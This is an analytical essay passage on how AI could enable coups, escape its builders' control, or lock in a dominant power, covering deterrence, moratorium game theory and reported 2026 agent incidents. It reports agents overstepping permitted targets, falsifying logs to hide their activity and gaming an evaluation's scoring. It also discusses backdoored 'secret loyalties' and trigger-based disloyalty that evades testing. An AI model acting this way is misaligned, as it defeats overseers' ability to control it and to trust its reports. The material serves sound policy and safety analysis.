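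A small group is a more serious candidate than one would expect from its size. It owns very little of what it needs, but it may be able to borrow nearly everything from the company or state it belongs to.

### How a small group could seize a state

Even a dictator depends on soldiers who will shoot, officials who will carry out orders and workers who will keep the power stations running, and any of them can refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

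Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, including in established democracies. If machines do the fighting, policing and administration, whoever commands the machines doesn't need anyone else's consent. Plotters also don't have to recruit thousands of people before they act, so they have less to fear from informers.

They describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Political or military leaders could openly replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. People who run an AI project could build *secret loyalties* into its systems. A military robot, for example, could pass every security test and then take part in a coup after the army deploys it. Finally, a few officials or executives could have exclusive access to systems with superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks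 and weapons design, and could use them to gather power until nobody could stop them.

In Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson distinguishes several possible forms of takeover. In a military coup, a group subverts existing armed forces. With "self-built hard power", a private group creates its own AI-controlled forces. In what he calls autocratisation, an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on their own office.

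Autocratisation looks like the easiest of these. An elected leader begins with the army, the civil service and considerable legitimacy, and can replace people one department at a time and defend each step as a way to save money. Building a private army is much harder. Robot factories are large and need a lot of power and materials, so the group would have to build them quickly or persuade the government that they were for something else. A military coup through secret loyalties doesn't require factories, but the army must first have automated enough of its forces for the loyal machines to defeat the rest.

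No one can fully use any of these routes until machines can do most of the jobs now done by people who might refuse to cooperate. States could also choose to keep humans in those jobs. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said AI should not be autonomous for major military actions.

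A rule requiring a human to be involved in military decisions could prevent some accidents, but it wouldn't do much to prevent a coup, because one general commanding a million robots would satisfy it. To keep the old protection against coups, a state would need many people in separate chains of command, each able to refuse, or AI systems that would refuse to help with a coup.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers train AI systems to follow rules against such misuse, let outsiders audit them for secret loyalties, and share access to the most capable systems among several groups. Governments could buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model couldn't control all of them. But wider access makes it easier for a spy to steal a model. A government worried mainly about China will therefore want to restrict access to a few trusted people, which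 a government worried about a coup will want to avoid.

A human coup might also help an AI system to take power. A comment on the forum version of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power, and couldn't easily use other humans to control it as it did so. If the AI then handed power back to the plotters, the commenter notes, this would be some evidence that alignment was working, but the plotters would get that evidence only after the AI had seized power.

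### Whether the builder would hold the power

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that as AI becomes more capable and autonomous, it will stop giving power to the people who use it and start absorbing power from them. If he is right, the first group to develop superintelligence wouldn't control it for long, if it ever did, and the race would only decide who introduced an uncontrollable power into the world. Talk of such a race usually assumes that the winner will be able to use what it has built.

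Aguirre defines *meaningful human control* as people being able to understand what the system is doing, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. This standard is demanding, but dropping any of the five requirements leaves an obvious gap. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a reply to another paper, makes the related point that humans who are nominally in control but can't exercise that control have lost it.

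Aguirre gives three reasons for thinking that nobody could meet this standard with a superintelligence. One is that control is adversarial, because people would be trying to restrain something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. He thinks any restraints they started with would eventually fail.

Another reason applies even to an AI with perfectly good intentions. Aguirre imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of their rapidly growing company, so that a week for the executive is almost a year for the company. The executive can't read the reports, let alone check them, and each order arrives after the situation it was meant for has passed.

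His last reason is that companies are developing AI in competition with one another. Competition rewards whoever delegates most to the machines, so careful control measures tend to lose out. He also expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to be much quicker than most people assume, which would leave little time to improve those measures. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 435* (2025) that the paper touches on some of the hardest parts of AI safety.

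The example of the slow executive shows that unaided humans couldn't supervise a superintelligence in detail, but they might still get what they wanted from it. Aguirre separates control from alignment, and a ruler whose AI is aligned with the ruler's wishes might never need to override it. A patient under anaesthetic likewise has no control over the surgeon but will probably be happy with the result. If the AI would stop when told to, even when it disagreed, the ruler is still the decisive entity, but if it would carry on because it knew better, the AI is the decisive entity.

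Developers trying to align an AI system have some advantages that no ruler ever had over a minister. They choose what the system learns from, and they can test copies of it in thousands of simulated situations that tempt it to misbehave. They can also examine its internal computations and go back to an earlier version if they dislike what they find. Other AI systems can help supervise it, which would help with the problem that human supervisors are too slow to keep up.

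The auditors would have to be trustworthy too. One plan is to have each generation of AI check a slightly more capable one, so that no step is very large. But errors can build up along the chain. If each step has a 95% chance of preserving the original goals, and the steps are independent, the goals have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten steps. Later systems might be better at correcting mistakes, which would improve the odds.

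*Control Inversion* concedes that a technical path to controlled superintelligence might exist. Developers would have to prove mathematically that parts of the system behave as intended, and expand its capabilities gradually. This would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. They could also choose not to build some kinds of system. In the earlier essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) writes that AI systems so far have been capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. The combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy would let machines replace people wholesale.

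Failed alignment might not end in conquest either. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* uses examples from evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents often cooperate with or avoid one another, and that a misaligned AGI would probably do the same with humans. But those examples involve agents that can hurt each other. By definition, humans could not seriously hurt an AI system with decisive power, so it would have much less reason to cooperate with them.

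Aguirre's argument therefore seems too strong when applied to every possible project, but quite plausible for a rushed one. A project a few weeks ahead of its rival has little time to test anything, so it could succeed and produce a decisive AI system with goals that nobody chose.

### What the 2026 incidents show

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in July 2026 and tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. It adds that the Australian government later said an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal. OpenAI's agents had also got into several US government websites, and reports of similar behaviour at other AI companies followed, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* in the Brazilian magazine Veja. Anthropic,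 for instance, disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

These incidents are evidence against the idea that a developer automatically controls what it builds, because large numbers of agents worked together on something nobody had authorised. The delay in tracing the attack is also worrying. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. In a week, a system that works 50 times faster than a person could do what would take a person almost a year.

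But the agents don't seem to have been trying to gain lasting power. METR's August 2026 *Brief independent investigation* of the Hugging Face attack concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. Agents are supposed to break into things in a cybersecurity test, and the failure was that these agents went outside the permitted targets. OpenAI contained them once it knew what had happened.

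Their limited aims are not very reassuring, because an agent that ignores its limits to score well on a test might, with far greater abilities, ignore them to secure more computers. People also hear only about the incidents that someone detects. The 2026 incidents make it more believable that the builder of a superintelligence would fail to control it, but they are weak evidence about whether a more capable system would want to rule, or could.

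### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rival states have reason to fear a leading AI project because the state building it would endanger everyone if it lost control of the AI, and might be able to dominate everyone if it kept control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this, in which rivals could protect themselves by threatening to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

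They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutually assured destruction. The sabotage could start with covert operations that spoil a model's training and escalate, at the extreme, to missile strikes on data centres. Because data centres are fairly easy to damage, Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, whether or not they have planned for it. A state wouldn't make an open bid for dominance, because that would provoke an attack it couldn't prevent.

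States could make the arrangement safer by telling each other in advance how they would escalate, building their data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them. *Superintelligence Strategy* also distinguishes two kinds of advantage a state might get from AI. *Subnuclear dominance* would let the state overpower others in most conflicts but leave nuclear deterrence intact. A *strategic monopoly* would overturn the nuclear balance as well. Rivals would have much more reason to risk war over a strategic monopoly, but they might not know which of the two a project was about to produce.

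Detection is a serious problem for the theory. A country that builds nuclear weapons needs enrichment plants or reactors, and usually tests a bomb. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether its computers are answering customers' questions or improving the next AI. The decisive advance could also be an algorithm that needs no new buildings. Spies might provide the missing information, and China may already see a good deal if Kokotajlo's contacts are right about how badly the companies protect themselves. Better security at those companies would therefore make deterrence less reliable.

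It is also unclear what should trigger the sabotage. Under mutually assured destruction, the trigger is a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else for long. AI models, by contrast, improve gradually, companies have ordinary commercial reasons for training them, and at no point does a project obviously become a bid for world domination. A state could advance in steps too small to justify a war. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining escalation thresholds and surveilling rival projects among the "wicked problems" that technical work alone can't solve.

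Sabotage also risks escalation. A cyberattack that ruins a training run may be deniable, but it might delay the target by only a few weeks. A missile strike would do more damage, but it would be an attack on the territory of a state that probably has nuclear weapons. In the Cold War, a country that retaliated would already have suffered a nuclear attack, whereas a saboteur has to strike first and risk losing its cities to prevent something that might not happen. Its threat to strike is credible only if it fears the other side's AI more than it fears a war.

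Sabotage also mostly just delays a project, because the target can rebuild, spread its work over many sites and move the most important parts underground. If AI makes cyber defence much better, a project that is far enough ahead may become difficult to sabotage just when its rivals most want to do it. Threats of sabotage could slow a leading state and might persuade it to negotiate, but they seem unlikely to hold it back for decades.

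They are even less useful against the other candidates. Mowshowitz criticizes *Superintelligence Strategy* for focusing narrowly on competition between states, when the same pressures apply to competition generally. If a president is filling the civil service with loyal AI systems, a foreign missile strike could not easily undo that. If an AI system has already copied itself onto computers in twenty countries, there may be no single target to hit.

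### When a moratorium serves each state's own interest

States might instead agree to stop. The usual objection is that each would cheat, because a state that stops while its rival continues will lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, uses a game-theoretic model to argue that this isn't always true. Two of its seven authors, one of them Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

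In the model, two states each choose once whether to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. The result depends on four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard. It is 0 when they are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of catastrophe, C, is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be compared with how good a safe win would be. Both states suffer it, whichever of them caused it.
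- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably a lead turns into victory.

If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Equal states have a 50% chance each. The winner's safety level, s, is the probability that its superintelligence doesn't cause a catastrophe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing brings a 15% risk, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Racing also makes a state faster, by an amount B = (1 − s)/σ. A state i facing a rival j then has an expected payoff of

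P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

Suppose two equal states are in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ at 0.1. If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but it also risks catastrophe.

If a catastrophe would be as bad as a safe win would be good (C = 1), racing against a rival that pauses is worth 0.57. Racing is also the better choice if the rival races. Both sides therefore race and get 0.275 each, although each would get 0.5 if both paused. Critics of a moratorium have this prisoner's dilemma in mind.

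With C at 3, racing against a pausing rival is worth only 0.33, so neither state wants to break an agreement to pause. But a state that expects its rival to race would still rather race too (−0.025) than pause and probably lose (about −0.19). Mutual pausing and mutual racing are now both stable, meaning that neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. With C at 10, each state would rather pause whatever the other does.

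Roussel and colleagues identify four "worlds" in this way:

| World | What is stable | Example, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, C = 1 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Equal states, C = 3 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Δ = 0.2, C = 2 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal states, C = 10 |

Subversion happens because the laggard has less to lose than the leader. A leader with Δ = 0.2 has an 88% chance of winning if both states pause, so it has little reason to take risks. The laggard has only a 12% chance if both pause, but it can raise that to 38% by racing while the leader pauses.

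An agreement to pause is stable when neither state would gain by breaking it. The laggard is the more tempted of the two, so the condition is

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

This gives a threshold of about 1.6 for the equal states in the example. The threshold rises towards about 4.2 as the leader gets further ahead. C must reach about 8.9 for both equal states to pause without any trust.

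These figures complicate the paper's claim that the temptation to race is greatest when states are evenly matched. A race between equals is hard to leave, because in this example it remains a stable outcome until C reaches 8.9. But equals also find it easiest to keep an agreement once both sides have made it, so they most need a reason to trust each other. When one state is well ahead, trust doesn't help much unless someone also makes stopping worthwhile for the state that is behind.

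Sharing the benefits of AI would do that by reducing the winner's advantage. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because corner-cutting then gives a state less of an advantage. A believable threat of sabotage should have a similar effect, since it would also reduce a state's gain from racing.

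The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in the model's equations, so σ works more like luck. The model also uses the same number, 1 − s, for the danger of racing and the speed that racing provides. If a government believed that racing was as fast as in the example but only 5% likely to end in catastrophe, its thresholds would be about 6.8 and 32, a far less encouraging result.

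A "pause" in the model is also temporary. The two states halt to make the technology as safe as possible, and then one of them still wins, with no risk of catastrophe. So a successful moratorium makes the arrival of the first superintelligent power safer but doesn't prevent it, and the state that was ahead will probably still get there first. If Aguirre is right that nobody can control a superintelligence, even a winner that had paused would face some risk, and the states would have to compare racing with never building one.

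Roussel and colleagues point out several other simplifications. Real states would make their choices repeatedly, wouldn't know exactly how far ahead they were, and would have to deal with elections and other domestic contests. There could be more than two states, and the loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence later.

What governments do depends on the value of C they believe in. The paper argues that this value is rising, and cites open letters from AI researchers, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and the creation of national AI safety institutes. It also cites President Biden's executive order on AI safety, but that evidence looks weaker now because Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025. Governments may not share their voters' fears, and companies in a rival country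 may press on regardless. In September 2025, a month before the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for it with about $53 billion of investment.

### Pauses and agreements up to November 2026

The leading AI companies did slow down at times in 2026, mostly for short periods and after something had gone wrong. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks in the summer. In September it paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

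A company that pauses alone takes the risk that the Subversion case describes. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

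On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Auditors might notice a secret loyalty or a badly contained agent. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it gives each company little assurance that its competitors will hold back.

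The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the longer history of cooperation between the two countries. Their governments first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in 2023. When American officials arrived in Switzerland for follow-up talks in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed their worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Even so, both sides agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

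The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities, in the spring of 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. This is better evidence for a rising C than an opinion poll, because governments changed what they did. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The American side calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump's officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

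The channel would mainly deal with accidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that one likely reason for using it would be an autonomous agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. The hotline could stop one side from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, which would make escalation less likely. Neither side would learn from it how capable the other's best systems were.

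The same article quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship can support. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. In the model's terms, a small gap should make an agreement easier to keep, but only if the two sides can first come to trust each other.

Xi said in Shenzhen that China and the United States should work together to keep AI under human control. At the same gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology, according to Veja. The two men remained friendly despite new disputes about chips and were expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Nothing they had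 announced limited how capable an AI system either country could build.

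## How a dominant entity could make its control permanent

An entity strong enough to override everyone else still has to stay in power. Past regimes lost power for a few recurring reasons, and AGI might remove most of them.

### Why past regimes ended

Finnveden and colleagues group these reasons under foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change, and internal rebellion.

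Foreign intervention includes military threats and the example set by richer countries, as well as invasion. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously richer and happier. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no outsiders to fear or envy. Nobody has set up a world government, but this is weak evidence that nobody will, because it hasn't been technically feasible for long.

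New technology can change which values are useful and which ideas spread. Farming led larger groups of people to live close together, which favoured hierarchy and so probably made people more accepting of it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Changes like these would stop at technological maturity, when nothing important was left to invent. Finnveden and colleagues think such changes would stop threatening a dominant regime well before then. An invention is most likely to decide a contest when the two sides are roughly equal, and a regime with most of the world's resources could adopt the invention too.

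Rebellions succeed either because soldiers and officials join them (or stand aside), or because the rebels can beat the regime's loyal supporters. A regime could prevent the first by replacing its soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems, and the second by being much stronger than its population.

Ending ageing might by itself do surprisingly little to keep dictators in power. In an interview, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), the researcher Anders Sandberg describes a statistical model of how a leader's age affects the risk of losing power. Authoritarian leaders in his data ruled for about 12 years on average, and he estimates that without ageing they would have ruled for only about four years more. The risk is high for a new dictator, falls as the dictator gets rid of rivals, and later slowly rises again, partly because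 of age. Most dictators are brought down by the people around them, and few die at home in bed.

Caplan, by contrast, put the chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Sandberg's is an average over many dictators and Stalin was unusually thorough in eliminating his rivals.

The four-year figure also assumes that the other dangers stay the same. Suppose, for simplicity, that each danger is constant from year to year. A 12-year average reign then implies a yearly risk of 1/12. If ending ageing raises the average to 16 years, the yearly risk is 1/16 from the other dangers and the remaining 1/48 from ageing. Removing the other dangers but not ageing would give an average reign of 48 years, and removing both would let the reign continue indefinitely. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a ruler could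 last by using AGI to deal with both ageing and disloyal colleagues.

It also measures only how long leaders last, and a regime can survive its leader's death and still change its policies. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

Karnofsky's Cold Takes post adds two more causes of change. Governments have never been able to see or control most of what happens in their territory, but better technology could let them control much more of it. Elected governments also usually want to improve things. If a very advanced society had few improvements left to make, its government might be more inclined to keep things as they are.

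Even if AGI removed all these causes of instability, something else might still bring the regime down. So Finnveden and colleagues also argue directly that an institution run by AGI systems could preserve a detailed statement of its values, pursue those values without drifting from them, and protect itself from disruption.

### Preserving a detailed statement of values

Writing lets people influence the distant future, but only crudely. Millions of people still consult the Bible, but they can't ask the people who wrote it what they would have thought about a technology invented last year. AGI could make such questions answerable. If *whole-brain emulation* (running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer) becomes possible, an institution could keep copies of its founders and consult them. Otherwise, an AI system could discuss difficult cases with the founders at length and store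 enough information to predict their views.

The values could be almost anything. An institution might exist to keep decisions democratic, enforce a ban on certain weapons, ensure that people revere a particular religion, or do whatever some group would have wanted.

The stored values also have to survive physical damage. The simplest method of *error correction* is to keep several copies, compare them regularly, and replace any that disagree with the majority. As an illustration, suppose an institution keeps nine copies and repairs them once a year, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of becoming corrupted during the year. It loses its correct majority only if at least five copies fail in the same year. There are 126 ways to choose five copies from nine, so the probability is about

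126 × (0.001)⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ a year

Over a billion years, the chance of this ever happening is about 1 in 8,000. A few extra copies make an enormous difference:

| Copies | Chance of losing the majority in a year | Chance over a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Almost certain |
| 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | Almost certain |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | About 3.4% |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | About 0.013% |

In reply to a reader, Finnveden worked through a more realistic case, estimating how much extra storage it would take to preserve a petabyte (a million gigabytes). He assumed that each bit has a chance of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of changing in a day, an error rate for ordinary computer memory. If the computer keeps five versions of each bit and resets them to the majority every day, the chance of any lasting error in a billion years is roughly 1 in 10,000. To guard against accidents such as earthquakes, he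 assumed copies at five separate sites, each with a 0.1% daily chance of losing its data and each replaced within a day. This takes 25 times the original storage, which would be a lot for everything a civilisation ever recorded but little for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers. Somebody would also have to keep servicing the hardware.

A similar method works for calculations. The computer performs each step several times on different hardware and uses the most common answer. The extra hardware needed grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from a trillion operations to a trillion trillion only doubles it.

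All these figures depend on the copies failing independently. Suppose the nine copies also face a one-in-a-billion chance each year that a single event corrupts all of them. That risk is about 8,000 times the risk of losing the majority through independent failures. Over a billion years, it adds up to a 63% chance of losing every copy, and keeping 900 copies instead of nine wouldn't reduce that chance.

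A faulty software update, a cyberattack or an order from someone with authority over every site could be such an event. Spreading the copies around the world protects them from earthquakes but not from a flaw they all share. The institution would need to use different hardware and software at different sites and ensure that no one person could change them all. Among threats from hostile actors, Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cyberattacks, because a hack that a divided world could survive might cause worldwide problems in a centralised one.

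### Carrying out the values without drift

A perfectly preserved text can still come to mean something else. The words of the US Constitution are easy to store, but judges have changed how they interpret them. An AI system could change in a similar way even without hardware errors, because it has to keep learning about the world to do its job.

Humans' values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Some of these changes probably helped our ancestors survive, and AI designers would have no reason to reproduce them. But humans also seem to store their values in their habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so learning something new can change what a person cares about. If AGI systems work the same way, no one could be confident that their values would stay fixed. If their goals can instead be stored separately from everything else they learn, error correction might be nearly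 enough to keep those goals from changing.

Changes in concepts would be especially hard to handle. Suppose an institution's goal is to protect "people", and a few centuries later the population includes brain emulations that can copy themselves a thousand times. The institution would have to decide whether each copy counts as a person, and its founders may never have considered that question.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could handle such cases by restoring an original copy of one of its AI systems. That copy would not have drifted, and would need to learn only what was necessary to judge the case. How it learned those facts might affect its answer, so the institution could restore several copies, brief them differently, let some of them comment on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the decision. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill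 compares this to letting the Supreme Court summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the Constitution means.

Regular resets would help with everyday work too. Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance of drifting each month. Without resets, the chance that it has drifted after a century is about 70%. If the institution restores it to its original state every month, that chance never rises above 0.1%. Important decisions could go to a majority vote of nine such systems. If they drift independently, the chance that most of them have drifted is 1.3 × 10⁻¹³, as in the storage example.

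Some jobs take too long for monthly resets, since a scientist who forgot everything each month would never finish a difficult project. Other copies that knew less about the project could supervise the scientist and approve each new idea. They might not understand all the details, but they could stop anything catastrophic. The institution could also watch for warning signs, such as a system recommending something that less informed versions of itself strongly oppose.

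The majority vote has the same weakness as the nine stored copies, though. It removes random drift, but not a mistake that all the voters are inclined to make. For example, an AI system in an institution devoted to creating as much happiness as possible might find an argument that a new kind of mind would be twice as happy for the same amount of energy. The argument could be wrong, and the new minds could feel nothing, but if every copy shares the flaw in reasoning that makes the argument persuasive, the restored originals would agree with it too. The institution might then spend the rest of history building these minds.

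Testing could miss a disloyal system that waits for a signal its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. To guard against this, the institution could supervise a system closely whenever something unprecedented happened, or inspect its internal computations for signs of such a plan. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit the resources could eventually make its AI systems highly transparent.

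A very cautious institution could avoid dangerous arguments by banning philosophy, or go further and halt technological progress. But philosophy and technology are hard to separate, because deciding how to use a powerful new technology often raises moral questions. An institution that stopped inventing things too early might also never be able to leave Earth, and staying would eventually destroy it.

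Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. They are less sure of this than of the rest of their argument. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't show that they have identified every possible source of drift.

Their caution seems right, because permanence requires extremely low failure rates. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs a yearly risk of failure below about 1 in 1.4 million, and for a trillion years the risk must be below about 1 in 1.4 trillion. Simulations could show that an AI behaves well in millions of situations its designers have imagined, but they provide much weaker evidence about situations nobody has imagined.

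*Until the stars burn out*, an essay on how long an AGI lock-in would last, suggests that a highly intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily keep things the same for as long as possible. It compares this to factory farming, which might end because technology makes it unnecessary or because people decide it conflicts with their values. Even so, a lock-in expected to end after 100 billion years would last longer than the universe has existed.

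### Preventing disruption

Natural disasters are a serious threat to humanity over very long periods. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If that risk stayed the same every century, humanity would have about a 37% chance of getting through the next million years.

A civilisation of AI systems should withstand natural threats much better. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because they can fill the sky with dust and kill the plants that people and animals depend on. AI systems could survive on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared. They wouldn't catch biological diseases, and error correction would suppress the random copying mistakes that let viruses evolve. The ageing Sun will start to make the Earth uninhabitable within a billion years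 or so, which leaves plenty of time to move elsewhere.

Deliberate attacks require a different defence. Finnveden and colleagues consider a *dominant institution*, which has uncontested military and economic power, can make any number of reliably loyal AI systems, and wants to stay in power. Its AI systems would do every essential job, so its opponents couldn't bring it down by going on strike. They would have to do active harm, which the institution could watch for.

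At the extreme, a dominant entity could assign each person an AI system that watches them all the time. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world output. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade. If it fell by a factor of 100, the cost would be $7 trillion a year, and a world with AGI might be far richer than today's.

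Finnveden and colleagues think that much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would have to control access to weapons that could destroy it or let a group defend itself successfully. It would also have to stop people from escaping into unclaimed space, where they could build a rival civilisation.

A dominant entity might also have to control some ideas. Human dictators censor their critics because the people who keep them in power might start to agree with those critics, but this would matter much less if the AI systems running everything were loyal. Censorship would then be useful only if some arguments could corrupt those systems, or if spreading some technical knowledge would be dangerous. For example, the entity might depend on an old type of AI because it was especially stable, and have to stop anyone from inventing a better one. Loyal AI systems might also struggle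 to supervise much more capable ones, because they might not understand what they were doing.

An institution could make its control permanent without leaving the population powerless. For example, it could make a revolution impossible but still let people change its policies by voting.

Finnveden and colleagues think their arguments about preserving values and preventing disruption are solid. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could stagnate completely. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. These are probabilities that such a society is possible, so the probability that one will exist is lower.

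### Immortal rulers, designed successors and self-modification

MacAskill describes several other ways people could make their values last. The simplest is to stay alive. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army.

This regime might be less stable than it sounds. As *AGI and Lock-in* points out, humans partly want things for themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict. For example, each copy of Stalin might want to be the one in charge. A ruler would be safer with AI systems that wanted the original ruler to stay in charge, even if they were less like the ruler than copies would be.

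Mortal people could also preserve their values by designing their successors. Most minds created after AGI will probably be AI systems, and designers will be able to choose those systems' goals. Parents might eventually be able to do the same for their children. MacAskill thinks the people of a future dictatorship would probably support the dictator sincerely because they would have been designed to, which would leave the dictator with little need for secret police.

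Designed successors could also make a society's values permanent without a dictator. If most people want their children and their AI systems to share their moral views, and everyone can easily arrange this, one generation's views could last indefinitely without anyone planning it for society as a whole. MacAskill worries that this would remove a source of moral progress. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas, and morality may work the same way. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Sandberg says that tests of Planck's claim have had mixed results, since some scientific revolutions happened without a change of generation.

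People might also be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A religious believer could remove their ability to doubt, or a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irreversible. Less extreme people might face social pressure to make themselves permanently disgusted by views that their community rejects. An edit would be especially hard to undo if it included a desire to keep it, as in "I want to obey my teacher, and I want to keep wanting this." An immortal ruler's edits to themselves could affect the long-run future much more than an ordinary citizen's would.

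### Treaties enforced by AI

Several powers could also make an arrangement among themselves permanent without any of them dominating the rest. Karnofsky thinks military competition is the cause of instability that technology is least likely to remove, because a government with complete control of its own society could still be attacked from outside. A peace treaty doesn't solve this if one side expects the other to break it, which political scientists call a *commitment problem*.

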